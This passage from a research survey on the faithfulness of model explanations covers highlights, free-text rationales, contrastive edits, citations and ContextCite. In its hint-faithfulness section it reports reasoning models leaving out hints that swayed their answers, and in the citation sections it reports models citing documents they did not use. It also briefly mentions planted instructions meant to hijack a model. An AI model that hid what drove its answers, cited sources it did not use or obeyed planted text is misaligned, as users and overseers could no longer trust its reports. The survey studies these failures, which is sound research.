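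In 2023, Choudhury and colleagues had annotators connect phrases across the two parts of natural language inference and fact-checking examples and label the relation between them. For the man who sits in one sentence and is "laying down" in the other, an annotator could connect the two verbs and label them as opposites. The phrases still come from the input, but the annotator adds the label, which supplies the information that the marked words lacked. This format is therefore already partly a structured explanation.

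Without such labels, a link doesn't identify the operation. A link may be enough for a bridge question, since connecting "Andrew Wood" in one paragraph to "Andrew Wood" in the other makes the step obvious. It is less helpful for the HotpotQA question of whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, because a link between the two lists of names doesn't show whether the model counted the names or guessed.

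## Tests of explanations that go beyond the input

Linking two highlighted passages can't supply a fact that neither contains, so Wiegreffe and colleagues consider highlights the wrong format for explanations in common-sense question answering and natural language inference. They contrast these tasks with information extraction, where part of the input is enough to predict the label, and people who see only that part can usually predict it too.

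Their experiments ask whether free-text explanations can have the same guarantee as select-then-predict models, in which the predictor sees only the explanation.

### Explaining first and predicting afterwards

Wiegreffe and colleagues trained copies of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E. Their pipeline has two parts, which they trained separately:

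1. An explainer reads the question or sentence pair and writes an explanation. It never sees a label during training.
2. A predictor reads the explanation, plus the answer options for CoS-E, and gives the label. It never sees the question.

They compared the pipeline with a joint model, in which a single T5 reads the input and writes the label followed by an explanation. The table gives the accuracy of both in percent and, for reference, that of a model trained only to give labels.

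| Dataset | Labels only | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E, three options | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E, five options | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

The pipeline has twice as many parameters as the joint model, but it scored 1.7 points lower on e-SNLI and more than 10 points lower on CoS-E.

One cause is that the explainer is not given the answer it has to justify, so it must first guess the answer. When the same predictor received the joint model's explanations instead, its accuracy on three-option CoS-E rose from 53.47% to 62.00%.

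The other cause is that the explanation doesn't repeat the question. In the hamburger example, the predictor has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" after reading only that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured this loss with human explanations. On five-option CoS-E, predictors reached 68.63% with only the explanation and 80.84% with the question as well. On e-SNLI the difference was only 1.05 points, probably because its annotators were told to write self-contained explanations.

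The results from these pipelines show that free text can fail the sufficiency test too. The written explanation for the hamburger question leaves out the question itself, though it supplies the common-sense fact that a highlight of the question's words would lack. None of the pipelines used highlights, so the results don't show how much accuracy a highlight would lose on the same questions.

The human explanations also reveal the answer to some extent, because the annotators knew the right answer when they wrote them. For example, the phrase "a good time" in one explanation is close to a paraphrase of the answer "have fun". On three-option CoS-E, the predictor reached 84.84% from human explanations alone, compared with 69.16% for the model given the question.

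### Testing whether label and explanation belong together

The joint model is more accurate, but it could learn to label texts and to write sensible explanations as separate skills. Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of whether it does.

The first, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If the label and the explanation depend on each other, they should break down at about the same level of noise. To score the explanations, Wiegreffe and colleagues used separately trained models:

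explanation quality = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

At a noise variance of 15, the joint model still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a valid explanation. At 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation included "a hamburger is a hamburger". The pattern was the same across the whole three-option dataset, where accuracy fell most between 15 and 20 and explanation quality was lowest at 20.

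The second test, feature importance agreement, uses gradients to find the input words that most affect the label and those that most affect the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the top 10, 20 or 30% of one set, retrained the model and measured the damage to the other output. Compared with hiding random words, hiding those that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more, and hiding those that mattered for the label did more damage to the explanations.

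The joint model passed both tests on all three datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and the tests are fairly easy to pass. Two unrelated skills in one network would probably fail at similar noise levels, because both receive the same noisy input. Two outputs can also depend on the same word for different reasons. "Friends" might lead the model to answer "have fun" through simple word association and also lead it to write a sentence about good times.

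### One model for highlights and free text

The joint model's format comes from WT5, which Narang and colleagues built by training T5 to give reasons on request. If the input starts with "explain", the model writes a label, then the word "explanation" and the reason. Without that prefix, it writes only the label. The same training method produces highlights if the training examples list marked passages instead of a newly written sentence. In both cases the label comes first, so the explanation can't influence it.

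Narang and colleagues asked five raters per example whether the explanation supported the predicted label, and counted the explanation as good if most said it did. The table gives results for the version with 11 billion parameters, with 100 rated examples per dataset.

| Dataset | Format | Accuracy (%) | Model's explanations rated good (%) | Human explanations rated good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
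| e-SNLI | Free text | 92.3 | 90 | 78 |
| CoS-E | Free text | 82.7 | 30 | 16 |
| Film reviews | Highlight | 99.0 | 94 | 99 |
| MultiRC | Highlight | 86.6 (F1) | 50 | 51 |

The ratings for CoS-E are low partly because the model learned from nonsensical explanations in that dataset. The ratings for MultiRC may be low because raters judged one marked passage at a time, while its questions need evidence from several sentences. A sentence with half of the evidence may not seem to support the answer, even if the complete highlight does.

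The model also needed fewer example explanations to learn to write free text than to learn to highlight passages. Narang and colleagues kept all the labels and removed most of the explanations. With only 100 explanations, the model's e-SNLI explanations still overlapped more with human ones than the best earlier system's did, and its CoS-E explanations were as good as before. On the film reviews, the quality of the highlights fell almost to zero as the number of explanations approached 100. On MultiRC, it was zero with fewer than 10,000 explanations. Narang and colleagues suggest that listing many passages takes more supervision than writing one sentence.

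These ratings measure plausibility. Narang and colleagues themselves warn that the model "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

### Adding common sense and then selecting from it

Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*, combine a highlight with a written explanation and put background knowledge between them. In one of their examples, the correct label is entailment, and the sentences concern men in a bicycle race and people riding bikes. Their system, RExC, works in five steps:

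1. A selector marks "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes", using the HardKuma method of Bastings and colleagues.
2. A language model trained on common-sense facts takes each marked phrase and generates short statements about it.
3. A second selector keeps the most relevant statements, such as "men are people" and "bicycle race requires bikes".
4. A text generator writes an explanation from these statements and the original input.
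5. A predictor gives the label, using the generator's final internal state and the input.

All parts except the common-sense model learn together from the correct labels and human-written explanations, so nobody has to mark words or choose statements for training.

The third step in effect highlights text in an enlarged input. "Bicycle race requires bikes" states the connection that a reader of the first highlight would otherwise have to infer.

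RExC reached an accuracy of 92.9% on e-SNLI and 83.6% on CoS-E, within 0.2 points of the best models that gave no explanations. Majumder and colleagues also asked people whether the explanations justified the model's correct answers. The raters answered "yes" for 93.9% of explanations on e-SNLI and 74.3% on CoS-E, compared with 82.7% and 53.9% for WT5. Without the marked words and the added knowledge, RExC's share of "yes" answers dropped to 81.2% and 44.1%.

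Majumder and colleagues then measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness for both selections. They scored each as the fall in accuracy after retraining, rather than the fall in confidence, so a score of 0.36 means that accuracy fell by 36 percentage points.

| Selection | Comprehensiveness, e-SNLI | CoS-E | Sufficiency, e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words chosen by RExC | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
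| Random words | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Statements chosen by RExC | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Random statements | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

RExC's choices did much better than random ones on both measures. On CoS-E, removing the chosen statements hurt the model's predictions more than removing the chosen words, as expected if the reason for an answer is often outside the question.

Removing the chosen statements lowered RExC's accuracy on CoS-E by 36 points, yet a version built without any marked words or statements was only 2.8 points less accurate than the full system. So a network can answer most of these questions without the statements, presumably because it already encodes many of the facts. The irrelevant statements left after the removal may have caused the extra errors. The scores are good evidence that RExC depends on its selected knowledge, but weaker evidence that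 the questions require it.

RExC also lacks the guarantee of a select-then-predict model, because its predictor receives the whole input along with the generator's internal state, so its prediction might not depend on the explanation. Majumder and colleagues therefore ran the two association tests from Wiegreffe and colleagues, and RExC passed both.

### Changing the text instead of marking it

An explanation can also go beyond the input by showing a slightly different text that would have produced a different answer. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) call this a contrastive edit because it explains why a model gave one answer and not another.

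In one example, someone writes to Ann that they will meet her "at the train station". Asked how Ann and her children are traveling, a model answers "by train". When MiCE replaces "the train station" with "your home on foot", the answer changes to "on foot". A highlight could mark "train station" but couldn't show which words would have led to the other answer.

MiCE produces its edits in two stages:

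1. An editor, based on T5, learns to fill gaps in texts so that they fit a given label. The gaps cover the words that most affect the label according to the model's gradients.
2. To explain a prediction, MiCE blanks out part of the text, gives the editor the alternative label and generates 15 ways to fill the gaps. It tests these on the model and searches for the smallest gaps that still change the answer, trying up to 55% of the words in each round.

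Ross and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa models for three tasks. The edits produced the alternative answer for 100% of film reviews, 99.2% of newsgroup posts and 91.5% of reading-comprehension questions. They changed an average of 17, 26 and 33% of the words, respectively. Blanking out random words instead raised these averages to 26, 38 and 44%. The edited texts were about as fluent as the originals, so the objection about broken text is weaker here than for deletion scores. But a reader comparing two passages that differ in a third of their words may not find the reason quickly.

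### Edits that express an absence

Unlike a highlight, an edit can add words that are missing from the input. In the neutral pair discussed earlier, the first sentence describes a shirtless man in white shorts, and the second says that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. Adding "runs along the sidewalk" to the first sentence should change the label to entailment, because it supplies the information whose absence made the pair neutral.

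Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use the medical term "pertinent negative" for something whose absence is necessary for a classification. In their example, a patient's cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. The counterpart, a pertinent positive, is much like a minimal sufficient subset.

To find a pertinent negative for an input x₀, Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the smallest addition δ that changes the class. They minimize:

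c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

The first term, f, is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. It has a lower limit so that the search doesn't keep reducing it after the class has changed. The next two terms keep the addition small. In the last term, AE is a network trained to reconstruct realistic inputs, so an addition that makes the input look unnatural increases the loss. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms.

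For a handwritten 3, the method finds a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5. The explanation is that the digit is a 3 because certain strokes are present and this line is absent.

Dhurandhar and colleagues worked with images, invoices and brain scans. Applying the idea to text is harder because any words can be inserted at any point, whereas an image has a fixed number of background pixels to fill in. Adding "you idiot" turns a harmless comment into an attack, but so would adding any of thousands of other insults. A single edit therefore gives only one example of what is missing, and the reader has to generalize from it. A written explanation can give the general reason, that the comment contains no insult.

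Editing the input can also help test whether a model combines facts. One example is the question about the director born in 1950 and the composer born in 1962. If changing the director's birth year to 1961 doesn't change the answer, but changing it to 1963 makes the model answer "the composer", the model is very probably comparing the two birth years. Changing it to 1990 would be less informative, because many rules besides a comparison could produce the same answer.

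Anyone with access to the model can check the effect of an edit to the input by running the model on the edited text. The result shows how the model behaves, although it doesn't establish why the edit made a difference. A written explanation doesn't come with such a test.

### Reasons that models leave out

A free-text explanation can give a true and relevant reason that played no part in the model's answer. Researchers often test for this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a suggestion that a particular answer is correct. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Many of these studies look at the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

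Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran such a test on multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, described that influence 59% of the time. A DeepSeek model without this training did so 7% of the time. Chua and Evans caution that describing hints is only one aspect of faithfulness.

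Where one looks for the admission also matters. Many reasoning models first produce a long working text and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight reasoning model:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Working text mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Working text omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

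A user who reads only the answer would learn of the hint in about a third of these cases, while the working text mentions it in about 88%. The second figure may overstate faithfulness because the study identified mentions by keywords, and a model could mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer.

The method used to detect an admission can change the result considerably. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Sonnet model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of text patterns and a second model rated 82.6% as faithful. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

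Because these hints are part of the input, a highlight could mark them, and deleting them would reveal their influence. The tests therefore show written explanations failing in a case well suited to highlights. The tests are less informative about reasons outside the text, since researchers can't remove a fact the model learned in training by editing the prompt.

### Predicting what a model will do next

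An explanation that describes how a model decides should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether explanations do this.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its judgment. A second model, the observer, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The two patients come from real data and differ in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues score the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

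gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets and averaged the results of five observers. For the 18 models they tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents.

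Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in 5.8% to 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models with reported results. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would avoid active measures because the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

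The written explanation gave a general rule that the model then did not follow. Highlighting "men" and "women" would have been more useful to a reader here, even though a highlight states no general principle.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in every family, which the researchers take as evidence of self-knowledge. But the advantage was small. It was largest for the GPT-5 family, where the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Even there, another model's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model might give for the same answer.

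### Objections to the tests and the effect of size

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations that language models write about themselves. One reason it gives is that these models can answer the same question differently from run to run, so a faithful explanation of one answer may fail to predict the next.

Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to estimate how much random variation in the models' answers lowers the scores. An observer who always knew the model's most likely answer could have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall has causes other than random variation.

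Models can also write their own contrastive edits, which are easier to check than a stated reason. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, models edited film reviews and sentence pairs in ways meant to change their own predictions. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the text that people had marked.

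That trend can't continue indefinitely, since the success rate can't exceed 100%. Mayne and colleagues found that written explanations improved with size across the six Qwen 3 models, but found no clear trend among proprietary models. Greater size may mainly help models that are still quite weak.

### Explanations as examples in a prompt

People also use written explanations to improve a model's answers. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four language models prompts with six solved examples each, and varied who explained the solutions. The model had got all of these examples wrong without help. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models.

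| Task | No explanations | Model's own | Human | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 |
| Recognizing sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 |
| Boolean logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 |
| Judging causes | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 |
| School mathematics | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 |

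Explanations made a large difference for sarcasm and Boolean logic, but they barely helped on common-sense questions and natural language inference, the tasks for which Wiegreffe and colleagues consider free text essential. Human explanations lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on common-sense questions and raised it by 0.2 on natural language inference. These models may already have learned the relevant facts, so the explanations could still be useful to a human reader.

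Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether faithful explanations make better examples. They scored the models' own explanations with two automatic measures. One averages three checks, such as whether the model detects that information is missing after important words are removed. The other checks whether rewriting the explanation to support a different answer makes the model give that answer. With either measure, choosing the highest-scoring explanations instead of random ones improved accuracy by only about one percentage point on average.

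The two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations. Part of this disagreement comes from how Dhaini and colleagues converted the first score into a yes-or-no judgment. They counted the top quarter of explanations in each dataset as faithful, whatever their scores. If three-quarters of the same explanations passed the second measure, the two measures would disagree on at least half of them, even if both ranked the explanations in the same order.

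## Language models that highlight or quote their sources

People often give a large language model documents along with a question. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model can take its answer from these passages (the context) or from what it learned in training. Highlighting the passages can explain the answer only if the model used them.

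An answer drawn from a supplied passage is easiest to tell apart from one drawn from memory when the two conflict. Suppose someone asks where Newport County A.F.C., a football club in Newport, Wales, has its headquarters, and supplies a passage that places them in Ankara, Turkey. A model that answers "Ankara" almost certainly used the passage, since nothing it learned in training would suggest that city. A model that answers "Newport" probably relied on memory, although it could also have copied the word from the club's name.

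### Highlights tested against a known source

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* uses such conflicts to test whether highlights reveal where an answer came from. The researchers first asked each model the question without any passage, then kept only the passages that contradicted its answer. They built four settings, shown here for the football club:

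| Setting | What the passages claim | Answers they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club's headquarters are in Ankara | Ankara |
| Irrelevant | A wrestling company's headquarters are in Santiago | Santiago |
| Double-conflicting | One places the club in Ankara, the other in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | The wrestling passage, then the Ankara passage | Santiago, Ankara |

Each passage gives a different answer, so the model's reply shows which passage it came from, and a highlight can be checked against that passage. Deletion scores don't provide a known source for this check.

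The tests covered four datasets and five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. They compared four ways of scoring the words in the prompt:

- Feature ablation replaces one token at a time with a blank and measures how far the model's score for its answer drops.
- Integrated gradients changes the input from blank text to the real text in ten steps and adds up each token's effect along the way.
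- Attention uses one attention head, a component that weights some tokens more than others. It takes the most influential head in the last layer and shows which tokens have the most weight.
- MechLight, the researchers' own method, searches the heads in every layer for the one that most favors the model's answer over the rival answer, then shows that head's weights.

The researchers mainly used the five highest-scoring tokens. They measured how much these scores reduce the uncertainty about which source the model used. For answers taken from a passage, they also measured how highly each method ranked the answer word, using the average of 1/rank. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 10 would give a score of 0.53.

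| Method | Uncertainty removed: passage or memory | Uncertainty removed: which of two passages | Answer word, one passage | Answer word, two passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% | 0.175 | – |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | – | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Attention | about 9% | – | 0.147 | 0.162 |

The one-passage figures are for the conflicting setting. A dash means the paper describes the result without giving a number. Some entries are medians and others are averages, so small differences mean little.

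Integrated gradients ranked the answer word nearly as highly as MechLight did, but its scores were a poor indicator of whether the model had used the passage. A highlight on "Ankara" may therefore be weak evidence that the model took the word from the passage. Integrated gradients and attention also did well on the usual deletion-based faithfulness scores, so a good score didn't guarantee that a highlight identified the source.

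The percentages are hard to interpret without a random baseline. The published formula estimates the remaining uncertainty from the five most similar examples. If both sources were equally common, scores unrelated to the source would still appear to remove about 17% of the uncertainty, because five neighbors often share a label by chance. The 9% figures are lower, so the actual calculation may have differed from the published formula. The researchers acknowledge that this measure can overfit, but a second measure that penalizes complexity gave similar results.

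MechLight also has an advantage because its choice of head depends on the source that the highlight is supposed to reveal. It chooses a head that favors the passage's answer when the model answered from the passage, and one that favors the remembered answer otherwise. This is much like label leakage in select-then-predict models. Anyone using MechLight this way also needs to know both candidate answers in advance.

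### Longer passages and missed answers

All four methods became less accurate on longer contexts. Passages averaged 38 and 45 in the two short datasets and about 590 and 700 in the two long ones. These figures are almost certainly in characters, because a passage in the shortest dataset is a single sentence such as "The capital of Algeria is Sukhumi." The long passages would then have only 100 to 120 words, far fewer than many retrieval systems supply. In one of the long datasets, all four methods had trouble ranking the answer word among the top ten. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause.

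With two long passages, attention and MechLight favored words in the first passage even when the answer came from the second, while feature ablation and integrated gradients favored the second passage, which was closer to the question. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern. The researchers suggest that both the models and the explanation methods may contribute to it. Since the methods disagreed on the same models, at least some of the pattern probably comes from the methods.

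The most striking failures are those in which the model copied its answer from the passage but none of the top five tokens was the answer. The researchers inspected 50 of these from each dataset and found three patterns:

- In about a third of the failures on short passages, the highlights were on punctuation or generic words such as "The" and "Fact:".
- In roughly half of the failures in one long dataset and a third in the other, they were on names or descriptions near the answer.
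- In a quarter to a half of the failures, depending on the dataset, they were on the question, for example on "What" or "Who".

Some of these highlights may mark words that helped the model find the answer, even though the test counts them as wrong. To copy the right name from a passage about a film, a model has to use words such as "director" and match them to the question, but the test counts only the copied name as correct. It is harder to argue that a highlighted comma helped the model.

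Sun's 2026 thesis includes this evaluation and also presents CLUE, a system that uses highlights to produce written explanations. Given a claim and two pieces of evidence, CLUE finds pairs of phrases that agree or conflict, then has a model explain its uncertainty by referring to them. Steering the model's attention towards these phrases made the explanations more faithful, but people found the explanations more helpful when the phrases were only named in the prompt. Sun suggests the phrases may be too fragmentary and leave out context readers need.

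### Asking the model to mark its own words

A simpler way to get a highlight is to ask the model which words led to its answer. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the reply is generated text like any other, so it may not reflect what produced the answer.

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) tested explanations in which Mistral and Llama 3 models named the words behind their answers. The researchers masked either these words or words that people had marked, then measured how much the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and an alternative changed. Overall, the models' choices were at least as faithful as the human ones, particularly when the researchers masked no more than 10% of the tokens.

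This is a fairly low standard, since human marks aren't based on how a model works. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that attribution methods, which calculate word scores from the model's behavior or internals, gave more faithful highlights than prompting the model to mark its own. The attribution highlights were also generally closer to human ones, especially after the models had been fine-tuned on the task. So a model can identify the words that influenced it more accurately than a human annotator does, but still less accurately than attribution methods do.

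One response is to train models on the calculated scores. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this:

1. The model classifies a text.
2. An attribution method finds the word with the most influence on that prediction.
3. The researchers build an explanation around this word and use it as a training target.

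For the film review, the target might name "horrendous". The researchers call these targets "pseudo-faithful" because faithful ones are unavailable. A model trained this way learns to reproduce the attribution method's choices, including its mistakes. A one-word target is also a poor fit for answers that depend on two facts together.

If a language model's output changes when the words it marked are deleted, that doesn't always mean those words mattered. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that removing a single comma can unexpectedly change a model's output. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's answers less accurate, so it may be explaining an answer it wouldn't have given to the question alone.

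### Quotes and citations

A model can also cite its sources as it writes. GopherCite (Menick and colleagues, 2022) was an early system designed to support its answers with verified quotes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a language model fine-tuned to cite retrieved documents in its responses. A program can verify a quote by searching for it in the source, but, as with a mask, this guarantees only where the words came from.

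In 2023, Gao and colleagues prompted models with examples of cited answers instead of training them to cite. Other methods leave a finished answer unchanged and use a second model to find passages that support it. A citation added this way can help with fact-checking, but it can't show what the first model used to produce the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if, in addition, the model received the document and the document causally affected the statement.

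Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. One document states this, while another says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that produces the answer from memory might cite the first document because it matches the answer, which would be correct but unfaithful. It might also cite the second because it contains the word "Berlin", which would be neither correct nor faithful. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for producing an answer from memory and then looking for a document to cite. If the model cites only the first document, the output is the same whether or not the model used it.

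A document can also affect an answer without supporting it. If a model misreads a passage and makes a false statement as a result, a search for supporting text would miss that passage, even though a person would need it to find the error.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, trained to give answers with citations. For each question, it received five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens. The experiment had three steps:

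1. The model answered the question with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered again with the altered document among its sources.

The added phrase was usually only two to four tokens long, so by itself it gave no reason to cite the document. The model repeated the original phrase in 63–70% of cases. How often it then cited the altered document depended on which kind of document it was:

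| Altered document | Cited for the added phrase |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant document, not cited before | 57% |
| Document cited before for something else | 55% |

The model cited planted text up to 57% of the time. The paper's abstract describes this as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the figure does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

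The experiment shows that a model can cite a document because it contains matching words, particularly if the document is on the right subject. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory. The model may have taken "Emperor penguin" from the original document and then cited every relevant document that contained those words. Cohere's procedure may make this more likely, because the model writes an answer without citations before it writes one with them. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model finds its answer, and that they tested only one model.

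They also give an example of misplaced citations. Someone asks how long the character Gabby was in a coma in the novel *The Choice*. The model cites three documents for the title, which was already in the question, but none for the answer, "three months". A score averaged over all the citations could still be high.

### Removing passages to see what changes

ContextCite finds the passages that affected an answer by running the model without them. It works on an answer that the model has already given:

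1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a random version of the context by keeping each sentence with probability one half.
3. Calculate the probability that the model would give the original answer from this version.
4. Repeat this, typically 32 times in all.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences remained.

The formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

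p is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is sentence i's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an invented example, b is −3 and the sentence about Ankara has a weight of 5. The probability of "Ankara" is about 0.88 with that sentence and about 0.05 without it.

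In one example, Llama 3 answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence context, and two of the sentences accounted for most of the context's effect on the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that the number of runs needed depends mainly on how many sentences affected the answer and grows only slowly with the length of the context. Even so, 32 runs take about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer.

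The ContextCite paper tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: HotpotQA, Wikipedia questions and news summaries. Even when ContextCite used only 32 runs of the model, removing its top sentences generally lowered the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those chosen by attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model.

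The method can also find hidden instructions in a document meant to hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the context in more than 95% of cases, though two of the test sets had only 20 and 22 examples. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire, not to the planted text. The model also refused without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

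Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two tests that Wallat and colleagues separate. They used ContextCite to find the sentences that led a model to its answer, then asked the same model whether those sentences supported the answer. Its judgments predicted whether the answer was correct substantially better when the model was given only those sentences than when it was given the whole context.

ContextCite has several weaknesses, and the main ones concern facts that work together:

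- If two sentences contain the same fact, removing either has little effect. This is the familiar case in which either cue is enough, and a sum of separate weights describes it badly.
- Removing one sentence can change another. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John.
- A conclusion may get no source at all. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement follows from the first, which is already part of the response, so removing the birth year from the context may not affect it.

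The last case is a small example of compositional reasoning. The age depends on the context indirectly, through a fact the model has already written down. Tracing it would require a link from the age to that earlier statement, another from the statement to the passage, and the subtraction used to calculate the age.

An absence is easier to trace when the text states it, because there are words to mark. When Llama 3 was asked how many points were scored in the third quarter of a football game, it answered zero, and the highest-scoring word was in the phrase "After a scoreless third quarter".

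### When the answer comes from memory

If a model answers entirely from memory, ContextCite should give every passage a score near zero. An empty highlight is then correct and useful, because readers can tell that the answer may not be based on the supplied text. Wallat and colleagues similarly suggest that a faithful model should either cite itself or leave out the citation.

Many highlighting methods can't return an empty result because they rank the words and always mark the top few. The 2025 evaluation also rescaled some of the methods' scores to a fixed total, which removes any sign that all the effects were small. Ranking methods need a cutoff below which they mark nothing.

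But a score near zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage. Suppose a passage says that Berlin is the capital of Germany. If the model has also memorized this fact, it would still answer "Berlin" without the passage, so the passage would score near zero even if the model had used it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a passage can get a low score even though it supports the answer.

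Changing the passage gives more information than removing it. If "Hamburg" replaces "Berlin" in the passage and the model then answers "Hamburg", the model can answer from the passage even when it conflicts with memory. This makes it more likely that the original answer, "Berlin", also came from the passage, but the conflict may itself have changed how the model answered.

The 2025 evaluation avoids this problem by using only passages that contradict the model's memory. Its researchers say that no comparable test exists for passages that agree with the model's memory, or for answers that combine the two sources. Agreement is probably the usual case when a search system works well. It is also where readers most need help, because the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the passage or from memory.

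A remembered fact may still have come from a document in the training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe related methods that estimate how leaving out training examples would change a model's answer. These methods could identify a document that contributed to the answer "Berlin", but the user would not have supplied that document, so no highlight of the prompt could include it.

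## What readers learn from marked text

A highlight on the right passage may still not help the reader. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights that connect a question to a worked answer. They prompted a language model to repeat the question with tags around its key facts, then write a step-by-step solution with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. The reader sees the same color on a fact in the question and on the step that relies on it.

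People who checked answers under a time limit took an average of 47 seconds with these highlights and 62 without them. The highlights also helped them recognize correct answers, but tended to make them believe wrong ones.

This could happen because the colors, like the marks on the two birth years, show where a fact came from but not whether the model used it properly. A hurried reader may take a matching color as support for the whole step. Nguyen and colleagues used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

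### Readers' judgments and HotpotQA scores

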